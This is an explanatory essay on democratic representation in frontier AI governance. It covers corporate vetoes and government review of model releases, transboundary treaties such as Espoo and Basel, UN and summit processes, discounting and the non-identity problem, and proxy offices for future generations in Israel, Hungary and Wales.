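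A single public director on a board of seven would lose every vote in which the other six opposed her. She could still see documents that outsiders never see and make the other directors explain themselves. That would be worth having, but it would give the public information more than a share in the decision. If confidentiality rules stopped her from sharing what she learned, her role might be worth very little.

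### The power to stop a release

A veto avoids this problem because its holder doesn't need a majority. *Shared Code* suggests that an outside organisation could hold a golden share, which would let it stop the company if the company violated its mission in specified ways. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee already has a similar power. Stokel-Walker reports that, under a 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general, the committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. But the public did not choose the committee's members, who are directors of OpenAI's foundation.

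The US government also has an unofficial veto. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats this as a licensing system in practice.

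No developer can easily ignore this, and the officials work for an elected president. In that sense it gives Americans more power over a release than any company exercise has. But in early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). So voters can't tell how much risk the officials accept, or whether they blocked a model because it was dangerous or for some other reason.

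Some secrecy is necessary. A full account of how a model helped testers design a pathogen could help a terrorist do the same. But the government could publish the level of risk it allows and the reasons for each decision while keeping the test results secret. The nuclear regulator, for example, publishes its safety goals but withholds plants' security plans. A few outsiders with security clearance could check whether the secret evidence supports the published reasons.

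OpenAI wants the government to have less power than this. According to its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules. The company would require the most capable models to be evaluated by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, before public release. But the center could only recommend safeguards, not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Federal law would also override state laws, such as SB 53, that cover the same risks.

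OpenAI has a fair point that the center is new and needs staff and expertise before it takes on more. A small agency that had to approve every model could also delay useful ones for months. Still, under this plan the company would decide and the public's representatives would only advise, so the government would be consulted the way citizens usually are, without the power to decide. OpenAI would also be one of the companies regulated under the plan it wrote. The nuclear industry's experience suggests that evaluators would get more cooperation if someone could stop a release when developers ignored them.

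### Who can take a developer to court

California's attorney general can act if OpenAI breaks its promises about its safety committee, because OpenAI made them in a memorandum of agreement with that office. Californians elect the attorney general, so this gives them an indirect way to enforce the committee's veto. The attorney general can also seek fines under SB 53, but residents can't bring such a case themselves.

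Anthropic's duties to the public are harder to enforce. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people its conduct affects. But experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) said the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it benefits society. Delaware law also lets only shareholders sue over a failure to strike this balance, so someone endangered by a model could not sue on that ground without owning shares. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough to sue. Anthropic acknowledged in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that its legal form does not make directors directly accountable to stakeholders other than shareholders, and gave this as a reason for creating the trust.

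Lawmakers could let more people sue. Under the US Clean Water Act, citizens can sue a polluter for breaking its permit if the government fails to act. Such cases are fairly simple to prove because the permit limits how much the plant may discharge and the company must report how much it did. People suing over catastrophic AI risk would have neither figure. Until a public body sets a limit and someone can measure compliance with it, wider rights to sue would mostly let people enforce whatever each developer had chosen to promise.

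Even then, these powers would belong mainly to Americans, and most of the people at risk live elsewhere.

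## Ways to represent other nations

A government that regulated its AI developers strictly could still leave most of the people at risk without a say, because it answers to its own voters. It can leave foreigners to bear the risks, just as a company can leave outsiders to bear the risks it creates. The EU banned the weedkiller paraquat in 2007, but for years afterwards a British factory kept making it for export to countries that still allowed it. The ban protected European farm workers but not the people who sprayed the exported chemical.

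Suppose a US AI regulator represented Americans perfectly and ignored everyone else. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so if a catastrophe killed people evenly around the world, the regulator would count about 4% of the deaths. Under the simple model of safety spending, it would stop reducing the risk once it was roughly 24 times the level that is best for everyone.

At $10 million a life, the American deaths in an extinction would be a loss of $3,400 trillion, while a developer might have $1 trillion to lose. A company left to itself would therefore do far worse at limiting the risk than a US government that considered only Americans. Foreigners would gain a great deal from good American regulation, even if US regulators ignored them. But much of the profit, tax revenue and military advantage from frontier AI would stay in the United States, which gives its government a reason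 to accept more risk than other countries would.

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) points out that each country can benefit from safety measures that others pay for, so all of them may spend too little. The paper allows that a powerful state may have enough at stake to provide much of the safety itself. In that case, a few states would still make the decisions for the rest.

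### What Kenya can do

Kenya has more than 50 million people and hosts no frontier developer. Its most direct way to influence one is to restrict access to its market. In 2023 the government suspended Worldcoin, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman that gave people cryptocurrency for scans of their eyes. Kenya could also block a chatbot. But a million Kenyan subscribers paying $20 a month would bring in only $240 million a year, which a company worth $2 trillion could easily give up. Kenyans would lose the chatbot and still be at risk, because a pandemic engineered with its help could reach Nairobi from anywhere.

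Kenyan courts can also act against foreign companies. In 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that content moderators could sue Meta in Kenya, rejecting Meta's argument that the courts had no power over it. People harmed by an AI model could try to sue its developer there too, but only after the harm had happened. If the developer kept little money in Kenya, they would need an American court to help them collect any damages.

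Kenya can make its views heard through diplomacy. It was one of the 27 countries that promised at the Seoul summit to define risk thresholds. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kenya also took part in discussions at the G7 summit in June 2026, where leaders had lunch with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But Kenya cannot inspect a laboratory in California or delay a model's release, and it does not get early access to models as US officials do.

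Kenya cannot take the United States to an international court without American consent. States sometimes consent. In the 1930s, Canada agreed to arbitration over a smelter in British Columbia whose fumes were damaging farms in Washington State. The tribunal awarded damages and limited the smelter's emissions, so a foreign complaint changed how a private company ran its plant. However, the two countries were on good terms, and the damage was already visible.

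### Telling the neighbours first

The Espoo Convention of 1991 (UNECE's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context*) gives foreigners a role before any harm occurs. It covers large projects such as nuclear plants and oil refineries, mostly in Europe. Article 3 requires a state to notify any country likely to suffer significant harm from a project, as early as possible and no later than it informs its own public. The notice describes the project, its possible effects across the border and the kind of decision the state may take.

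If the neighbour wants to take part, it receives the environmental assessment, and its residents can comment on the same terms as the planning state's own. The two governments then discuss alternatives and ways to reduce the harm. According to UNECE, the UN commission that administers the treaty, the final decision must take the foreign comments into account. The planning state can still build despite an objection.

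Lithuania invoked the Espoo Convention over Belarus's first nuclear plant, at Ostrovets, about 50 kilometres from the Lithuanian capital, Vilnius. Lithuania had been involved in the assessment since 2008, but Belarus left its safety questions unanswered, a Lithuanian minister complained in 15min's *Lithuania's concerns over Astravyets nuclear facility are justified*. Lithuania took the case to the committee that monitors compliance, which found nearly two years later, in April 2013, that Belarus had chosen the site before informing Lithuania, according to the Lithuanian Foreign Ministry's *The Espoo Convention’s Implementation Committee finds that Belarus breached the international convention*.

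Belarus started building later that year. In 2014 the treaty's members ruled that it had been in breach when construction began, and asked it to cooperate with Lithuania and seek an independent assessment of the site (NucNet, *Belarus nuclear plant in non-compliance with Espoo Convention*). They postponed their next ruling in 2017, then decided in February 2019 that Belarus had not given enough information to justify its choice of site (Charter97, *Belarus Recognized As Offender Of ESPOO Convention When Constructing NPP*). The first reactor began supplying electricity in November 2020, and the members reaffirmed the breach a month later. In March 2026 Lithuania was still objecting, and Belarus was considering a third reactor, according to the Council of the EU's *Environmental and safety implications of the Belarusian Nuclear Power Plant in Ostrovets* (2026).

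Eighteen years of procedure under the treaty did not get the plant moved. Lithuania did reduce what Belarus could earn from the plant by refusing to buy its electricity, but it did so by restricting market access, not by using the treaty.

Nobody seems to have counted how often Espoo consultations change a project. The treaty probably works better than the Ostrovets dispute suggests, because that case is unusually bitter and friendly neighbours may settle their differences without a formal complaint. But the treaty's members don't always accept their own committee's findings. Bankwatch, a network of environmental groups, says they refused to endorse a 2014 finding against Ukraine, which had extended the life of two old reactors without considering its neighbours. Bankwatch blames pressure from EU countries with nuclear plants.

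A similar treaty for AI would face an extra problem because no US law requires a developer to get a permit before training a model. A nuclear plant does need one, so foreigners can send their comments to the officials who decide whether to grant it. A government could still tell other countries when one of its companies planned to train a much more capable system, and what was known about the dangers. Even this would be an improvement. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for frontier AI risks. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, and the exchange of risk information across borders was another clear gap.

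### Asking for consent

Some treaties on hazardous exports let importing governments refuse them, under a procedure called prior informed consent. Under the Basel Convention of 1989, a country may not allow hazardous waste to be exported until the importing government agrees in writing. Under the Rotterdam Convention of 1998, which covers listed pesticides and industrial chemicals, each importing country states whether it will accept a chemical, and exporting countries must make their companies comply with that decision.

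A refusal should be final, but enforcing it can take years. In 2013 and 2014 a Canadian company shipped containers of household rubbish to the Philippines, labelled as plastic for recycling. Canada took back 69 of them in 2019, after the Philippines had recalled its ambassador. No good count exists of the shipments the two treaties have stopped. The economists Derek Kellenberg and Arik Levinson compared trade in waste before and after countries joined the Basel Convention, and found almost no evidence that it had reduced the total. Importing governments may have agreed to most of the trade, so this doesn't show that consent is useless, but refusals can't have been common enough to make much difference overall.

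Consent works well for pesticides because a country that refuses a shipment avoids most of the harm, but a country that refuses an AI model loses the benefits and still faces most of the catastrophic risk. Consent could protect Kenyans from an engineered pandemic only if it covered the model's release everywhere, which would give Kenya a veto over what Americans and Indians may use.

### Where countries discuss AI together

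As of late 2026, most countries can take part in at least one international discussion of AI, but these discussions have had little effect on developers' rules.

| Body | Who takes part | Powers | Effect on developers' rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, appointed by the General Assembly | Publishes an annual report | None directly |
| UN Global Dialogue | Any UN member state, plus companies and other groups | Discusses AI for up to two days a year | None so far |
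| AI summits | Governments and companies that the host invites | Issues non-binding declarations | Companies promised safety frameworks at Seoul |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | The G20 | Not yet agreed | Would ask for openness and independent checks |

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created both the panel and the Dialogue. The panel's members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Their reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and neither body's remit includes military AI. The panel's first report, published in July 2026, addressed catastrophic risk directly. The panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases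 preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). But Tanner and colleagues report that the co-chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue in Geneva that month, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that the meeting's co-chairs saw agreement emerging on AI's promise for development, unequal access to AI, human rights and the need for cooperation. None of these areas covers how much risk a company may take. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), written by legal scholars for EJIL: Talk!, describes access to the technology as the subject most likely to produce commitments.

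The Dialogue could become more ambitious. The co-chairs of the next one, in New York in May 2027, must try to get governments to agree on priorities for governing AI. Those might include two proposals from *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (Hausenloy and Dennis, 2023). The UN would consult countries on the level of global risk they would accept, and it would submit companies' safety plans to international scrutiny. Either step would give people in other countries a part in decisions that now exclude them.

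The summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 with fewer than 30 countries. They have influenced developers more than the UN has, because the companies' promise to publish frameworks came out of the Seoul summit. As more countries have joined, the summits have moved away from their original subject. In February 2026, 86 countries and two international organisations signed a declaration in New Delhi. It contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Geneva will host the next summit in June 2027.

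On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a Manchester Compact, which Britain hopes to agree when it chairs the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes a plan in which humans would keep control of AI, and developers would disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts would check that developers were managing the dangers, and governments would keep AI out of the hands of bad actors. The UK's AI Security Institute is drafting international standards for the G20 to discuss.

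Andy Burnham's proposal for a global AI deal through the UK's G20 presidency is the closest to developers' own rules, but so far it includes no limit on risk. The G20 consists of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union, and its agreements aren't legally binding. Kenya would take part only through the African Union, and Pakistan, with about 250 million people, would have no seat. According to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026), Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

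### Would the United States and China agree?

In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. The two countries are building rival groups. Twenty-nine countries have signed an agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization, while 24 parties belong to Pax Silica, an American initiative on chip and mineral supply. The United States also voted against appointing the UN panel, a measure that passed by 117 votes to two. Yet both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, perhaps because it required so little of them.

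Rival nations have agreed before to stop imposing a risk on other countries. Nuclear tests in the atmosphere spread fallout over countries that had no nuclear weapons. In 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban such tests. France kept testing in the South Pacific, so Australia and New Zealand sued it at the International Court of Justice in 1973. France ignored the court's interim order, but announced the following year that it would move its tests underground.

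The ban on atmospheric nuclear tests is an encouraging precedent, but a limit on frontier AI would be harder to agree on. Other countries could detect fallout for themselves, whereas a training run leaves much less evidence. The nuclear powers could also continue testing underground, so they gave up little. An American developer that had to wait for foreign approval might fall behind a Chinese one that did not. Sharing information about risks and incidents would cause much less delay, so it is a more realistic place to start.

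### Vetoes and unrepresentative governments

If every country could block a model, the most cautious government would decide for everyone, or a hostile one would sell its vote. The Rotterdam Convention has a similar problem. It was meant to protect importing countries, but its members add chemicals to its list by consensus, and a few of them, including exporters, have kept chrysotile asbestos off the list since 2006.

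Countries can share power without each having a veto. Members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers. That majority must include a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others, and the decision binds every member. A treaty on AI could set a limit on catastrophic risk in the same way. But the United States and China would have to join first, and they might refuse if other members could outvote them.

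Giving every government an equal vote may not represent people fairly. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote in the UN General Assembly as India, with over 1.4 billion. Many governments also face no real elections, so a seat for Belarus gives Belarusians little influence. The consultation before the Global Dialogue suggests that governments' priorities can also differ from those of other groups. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank building countries' capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. However, the other groups were organisations, not a sample of the public, and a government whose people lack electricity or internet access may be right to put capacity first.

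This is a good objection to treating a government's consent as its people's consent. It is a weaker argument for leaving foreigners out altogether, since a developer in California represents Belarusians even less than their government does. Espoo partly avoids the problem by letting foreign residents comment directly. Organisers can also choose people by lot from around the world. The Global Assembly on the climate did this in 2021 with 100 members, although no government had to act on what they said.

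## Ways to represent future generations

Future people can't vote or bargain, and they can't reward or dismiss their representatives. A Kenyan today can write to her government, try to sue a foreign developer or stop paying for its chatbot, but someone born in 2150 can do none of this to the people who took risks in 2026. Even democracies often neglect future people and favour policies with quick benefits, according to *Democracy and Future Generations* (Blog of the APA, 2025). They have to rely on a proxy representative, a person or office appointed to speak for people who cannot speak for themselves.

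If humanity lasts as long as a typical species, it has hundreds of thousands of years left. In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, John and MacAskill expect future people to outnumber the living by thousands or millions to one.

### How discounting shrinks future losses

Economists usually count a future loss as smaller than the same loss today. At a discount rate of r a year, a loss of L in t years has a present value of

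L / (1 + r)^t

The choice of rate makes an enormous difference over long periods. These are the present values of a $1 trillion loss:

| When the loss happens | At 1% a year | At 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| In 100 years | $370 billion | $7.6 billion |
| In 200 years | $137 billion | $58 million |
| In 500 years | $6.9 billion | $25 |

A government that used the 5% rate would refuse to spend $30 today to prevent a $1 trillion disaster in 500 years.

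Some reasons for discounting are good. Invested money grows, so a government could give people $1 trillion in 100 years by setting aside $7.6 billion now at a 5% return. But that helps only if somebody sets the money aside, and no fund can compensate people for extinction. Future people will probably also be richer, so an extra dollar will matter less to them. This justifies discounting their money but not their lives, because people value their lives more as they get richer. Humanity might also die out for some other reason before the loss happens. A 0.1% chance of that each year justifies a discount rate of about 0.1%, not 5%.

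The most disputed reason is pure time preference, or caring less about a harm just because it comes later. John and MacAskill want governments to set this part of the discount rate at zero when they assess new laws. Some economists prefer a small positive rate, because a zero rate could require living people to give up almost everything for the sake of a much larger future population. This worry about how much one generation owes is fair, but a death in 2126 is just as bad for the person who dies as a death today.

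Discounting matters less for AI than for nuclear waste, because an AI catastrophe could happen soon and kill people who are already alive. Jones found that heavy spending on AI safety was usually justified even if future generations were given no weight. The discount rate mainly affects how much weight to give people who would never be born if humanity went extinct.

### Whether we can wrong people who owe us their existence

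In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a community that chooses a risky energy policy because it allows slightly higher living standards for the next century. The community buries nuclear waste, and many centuries later an earthquake releases radiation that kills thousands. The community seems to have wronged them. But its choice also affected who met whom and when they had children, so after a few centuries nobody alive would have existed under the safer policy. If the victims had lives worth living, the risky policy was not worse for them, since without it they would never have been born. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

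Releasing a powerful AI model would change where people work and whom they meet, and therefore who is born. A developer could then argue that the victims of a disaster in 2150 would not have existed without the release.

Parfit himself replied that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone in particular. If the same number of people will live either way, the outcome is worse if those who live are worse off than the people who would have lived instead. This principle doesn't cover choices that change how many people will live. Extending it by adding up everyone's well-being implies that a vast population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, very happy one. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion and never found a theory that fully satisfied him.

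The philosopher James Woodward replied that an act can violate someone's rights without leaving them worse off. Suppose an airline refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race, and the plane then crashes. The refusal saved his life but still wronged him. Likewise, people killed by an AI system in 2150 could complain about being killed even if they would not otherwise have existed. Parfit answered that people who are glad to be alive might waive their rights. Perhaps some would, but a developer can't assume that all would.

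Extinction is a harder case, because it leaves no later generations to have rights. Someone who thinks an act is wrong only if it wrongs a particular person would count only the people alive when it happened. Parfit, by contrast, thought that a war that killed 99% of humanity would be far closer to peace than to a war that killed everyone, because the survivors of that war could rebuild a civilisation that might last for millions of years. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued that many things people value, such as medical research, would lose much of their point if nobody came afterwards. On that view, living people have their own reasons to want humanity to continue, so a vote among them would protect future generations to some extent.

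A proxy for future generations could start work before philosophers settle whether it would be a loss if those generations never existed. Trustees already manage money for grandchildren who have not been conceived, and a proxy could likewise speak for whoever turns out to exist. Such a proxy would be enough for disasters with survivors, because later generations would still be born. Giving extra weight to extinction because of the generations it would prevent requires something like Parfit's view that their absence would be a loss.

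### Why a proxy might want AI sooner

Future people would also benefit from AI, for example if it cured diseases or helped prevent pandemics. Suppose other dangers pose a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year, and advanced AI would remove those dangers. Delaying AI for ten years would then add about one percentage point of risk. A proxy should support the delay if it cut the risk from AI from 5% to 0.5%, as in Noetel's survey question, because that would remove 4.5 points of risk. The proxy should oppose the delay if it cut the risk only from 1% to 0.5%. It should also oppose a permanent ban, since a yearly risk of 0.1% adds up to a 63% chance of extinction within a thousand years.

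A proxy for future generations would still sometimes disagree with a well-informed public. Jones's model shows that living people may have good reason to accept a large risk of extinction in exchange for much longer lives. Many of them would lose a great deal by waiting, because they would die before safer AI arrived. Someone born in 2150 would lose very little if life-extending treatments came in 2060 rather than 2040, and would much prefer that the living did not take the risk.

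### Experiments with later generations

*Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment on whether people would give up money for strangers who came after them. Participants played in groups of five, called generations. Each member could take up to 20 units from a pool of 100. If the group took 50 units or fewer, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, all later groups got nothing. After each group there was an 80% chance of another.

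When members chose individually, 68% took no more than their fair share of ten units. But of the 18 pools that had a second group waiting, only four refilled, and no full pool reached a fourth group. In another 20 games, members voted on how much each should take, and everyone received the median of the five votes. All 20 pools lasted until their games ended.

A simplified calculation shows why voting worked so well. Suppose that cooperators take 10 units, defectors take 20 and groups of five form at random. Without a vote, a single defector exhausts the pool, because the group then takes 60 units. If 68% of people cooperate, only 15% of groups will have no defectors. With a vote, three cooperators are enough to preserve the pool, and 81% of groups will have at least three. Voting also raised the share of cooperators to 88%, perhaps because people no longer feared that others would take advantage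 of them. At that level, cooperators have a majority in 99% of groups.

The vote had to bind all five members to be effective. When it bound only three, far fewer pools survived. In simulations based on participants' choices, 1.5% of pools lasted 15 generations, compared with 84% when the vote bound all five. A safety limit that binds three AI developers and leaves two free could fail in the same way.

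Nobody in this experiment spoke for later groups. Voting protected them because most voters were willing to give something up. The result is encouraging for proposals to give the living public a say, but a selfish majority would have voted to empty the pool.

In *Negotiating with the future* (2016), Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues tested whether a proxy could help future generations. Groups of three students at a Japanese university had ten minutes to choose between two sums to share. Taking 3,600 yen reduced both of the next group's options by 900 yen, while taking 2,700 yen left them unchanged. In some groups, one member had to negotiate for the later groups but was still paid from the present group's money.

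Of the 35 groups with a proxy, 21 (60%) chose the sustainable option, compared with seven of the 25 (28%) without one. The proxies seem to have persuaded people, as 54% of the other members ended up favouring the sustainable option, compared with 28% of members in groups without a proxy. The difference in group choices was largest where a questionnaire had classed at least one member as less concerned for others. Thirteen of the 21 such groups with a proxy chose sustainably, compared with none of the nine without one.

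The 60 groups formed 12 chains, and each group could see what earlier groups in its chain had chosen, so their choices were not independent. Among the first groups in each chain, which had no predecessors to copy, five of the seven with a proxy chose sustainably, compared with one of the five without. This difference is in the same direction as the overall result, but the sample is too small to settle anything. Kamijo and colleagues also warn that Japanese students may have felt pressure to play the role their professors gave them.

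Later studies support parts of these results. *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future* (Lohse and Waichman, 2020) found that groups in a laboratory version of the first game also tended to fail later generations when members acted individually. Letting members punish one another helped only partly. *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* reports an experiment that used the Japanese game with the general public in Bangladesh. But Tatsuyoshi Saijo worked on both the Japanese and Bangladeshi experiments, so the effect of a proxy still needs more independent testing.

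These games are also much simpler than decisions about AI. Players knew exactly what would hurt the next group and gave up small sums. A proxy at an AI company would face uncertain risks and colleagues with fortunes at stake, and would probably have much less than a third of the votes.

### Offices in Israel, Hungary and Wales

Several governments have appointed real proxies. Rose and Hoffmann (2026), in *Democratic Governance for the Future*, describe three of the best known.

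| | Israel, 2001–2006 | Hungary, 2008–2011 | Wales, since 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main powers | Review bills, propose laws, delay votes | Investigate complaints, go to court, suspend harmful official decisions | Advise public bodies and publish recommendations |
| Staff | Up to 4 | 35 | 27 |
| A decision it changed | Sped up a law on schooling for disabled children | Stopped a Budapest district plan that would have increased pollution | Helped bring in a duty on responsible public purchasing |
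| What happened to it | Parliament left the post empty, then abolished it | Lost its independence | Still operating |

Israel's commissioner for future generations, the former judge Shlomo Shoham, could delay a bill by taking as long as he needed to prepare an opinion on it. He told government representatives informally that he might use this power if they did not move faster on disabled children's schooling. According to the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017), he used it rarely and only behind the scenes, because delays antagonised everyone.

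Members of parliament still thought the commission cost too much and interfered too much in their work. One complained that it did not separate giving facts from "determining morally what is good and what is bad". Nobody replaced Shoham when his term ended in 2006, and parliament formally abolished the post in 2010.

Hungary's parliament voted almost unanimously to create an ombudsman for future generations. The first ombudsman, Sándor Fülöp, handled about 200 substantial complaints a year, as he recalled in the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Interview with new trustee Dr. Sándor Fülöp* (2016). After Viktor Orbán's coalition won a two-thirds majority, it placed the ombudsman under the general human rights commissioner, and he could no longer act without the commissioner's agreement. Fülöp resigned in 2012. He credited the hundreds of non-profits and religious groups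 that had supported the office with preventing its complete abolition.

The Welsh commissioner cannot block anything, but public bodies must follow the commissioner's recommendations or publish a good reason for not doing so. In a written answer to the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, the government called the commissioner a leading factor in the 2023 purchasing duty (2026). But a Senedd committee concluded that the law lacks the power to hold public bodies to account (Senedd, *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised*, 2026). Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues report in *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* (2026) that most such offices likewise rely on advocacy and reporting instead of binding authority.

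Power seems to have made the Israeli and Hungarian offices for future generations vulnerable. Rose (2024), in *Can we represent future generations in myopic democracies?*, gave eight independent offices scores out of 21 for their formal powers. Hungary's original office scored 19 and Israel's 15, and neither survived. The Welsh office scored 12 and survived. But governments also closed two weak offices, in France and Britain, and Rose concludes that offices last best when they are neither too strong nor too weak.

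Eight cases is a small sample, and the Hungarian one has another possible explanation. The same reform also turned the country's other specialised ombudsmen into deputies, according to AJBH's *The Role of the Ombudsman*, so Orbán's government may have wanted fewer independent watchdogs of any kind.

### John and MacAskill's proposals

John and MacAskill take the experience of Israel and Hungary as a reason to begin with modest reforms. They propose government research institutes that study long-term trends, and statements on how new laws would affect later generations. They also propose permanent futures assemblies of 50 to 250 citizens, chosen by lot, who would serve for about two years and give non-binding advice.

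Their most ambitious proposal is a second house of parliament devoted to future generations. Every law would need its consent. Its members, mostly chosen by lot, would receive pensions that depended on how well their decisions had turned out decades later. Some experimental evidence supports giving people a stake in the future. In Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021), participants left more for the next generation when they had a 50% chance of belonging to it. The effect disappeared when participants heard recordings of people chatting, so it may be fragile.

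Such pensions would work badly for extinction risks. A member who approved a 5% risk would have a 95% chance of collecting a full pension, and in the other 5% of cases would be dead, so losing the pension would not affect them. It would be better to judge members on how well they had used the available evidence.

### A proxy with power over AI risk

The existing offices would need changes to deal with AI. Israel's law excluded foreign and security policy, and governments increasingly treat frontier AI as a security matter. The Welsh commissioner oversees public bodies, not companies. Hungary's original office is the closest model, because the ombudsman could demand information from businesses and enter sites where irreversible environmental damage was imminent.

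Someone other than the developers or a single governing party would need to appoint a proxy for future generations in AI rule-making. Hungary required two-thirds of parliament to elect its ombudsman for a six-year term, longer than parliament's own. That gives a proxy broad support at the start, although a later government with enough seats can still undo the arrangement. Another approach is to ask whom future people would accept. The Living Library's *Who should represent future generations in climate planning?* relays the argument that communities already suffering from climate change are best placed to speak for them. AI has no obvious equivalent, because the victims of today's cyberattacks have not lived through anything like a catastrophe.

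The proxy would also need to see developers' test results, incident reports and unpublished risk assessments. It should publish its estimate of the risk separately from its value judgments, such as how much it discounts the future and how much weight it gives AI's benefits. This would answer the Israeli complaint about mixing facts with morals. A parliament could then accept the estimate and still choose a different risk tolerance.

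A temporary veto seems the best compromise on how much power to give the proxy. It might let the proxy stop a training run or release for 90 days if the risk appeared to exceed a public limit, or if the developer withheld evidence. A regulator or parliament would then have to decide and publish its reasons. Ninety days could matter greatly to patients waiting for a new drug, so the proxy should also have to state what harm the delay could do. The veto would need to cover every developer in the country, but it would not bind developers abroad.

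Future people could not complain if the proxy served them badly. The proxy could also justify almost any sacrifice by pointing to a million future people for every living one. Long-term forecasts can go wrong too. *Evaluation of Longtermist Institutional Reform* cites predictions that a growing population would exhaust the world's resources. These predictions were mistaken, but they inspired mass sterilisation and population control in India and China.

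A proxy for future generations should be able to delay a decision but not make the final one. Courts could stop it from exceeding its powers, and parliament could overrule its veto in a public vote. Outside experts could compare its forecasts of smaller incidents with what actually happened. A citizens' assembly could review its work every few years, which would be a stronger check than Anthropic's self-selecting trustees face. None of them would know what people in 2150 will want, but they could tell whether the proxy had estimated AI's benefits as carefully as its dangers.
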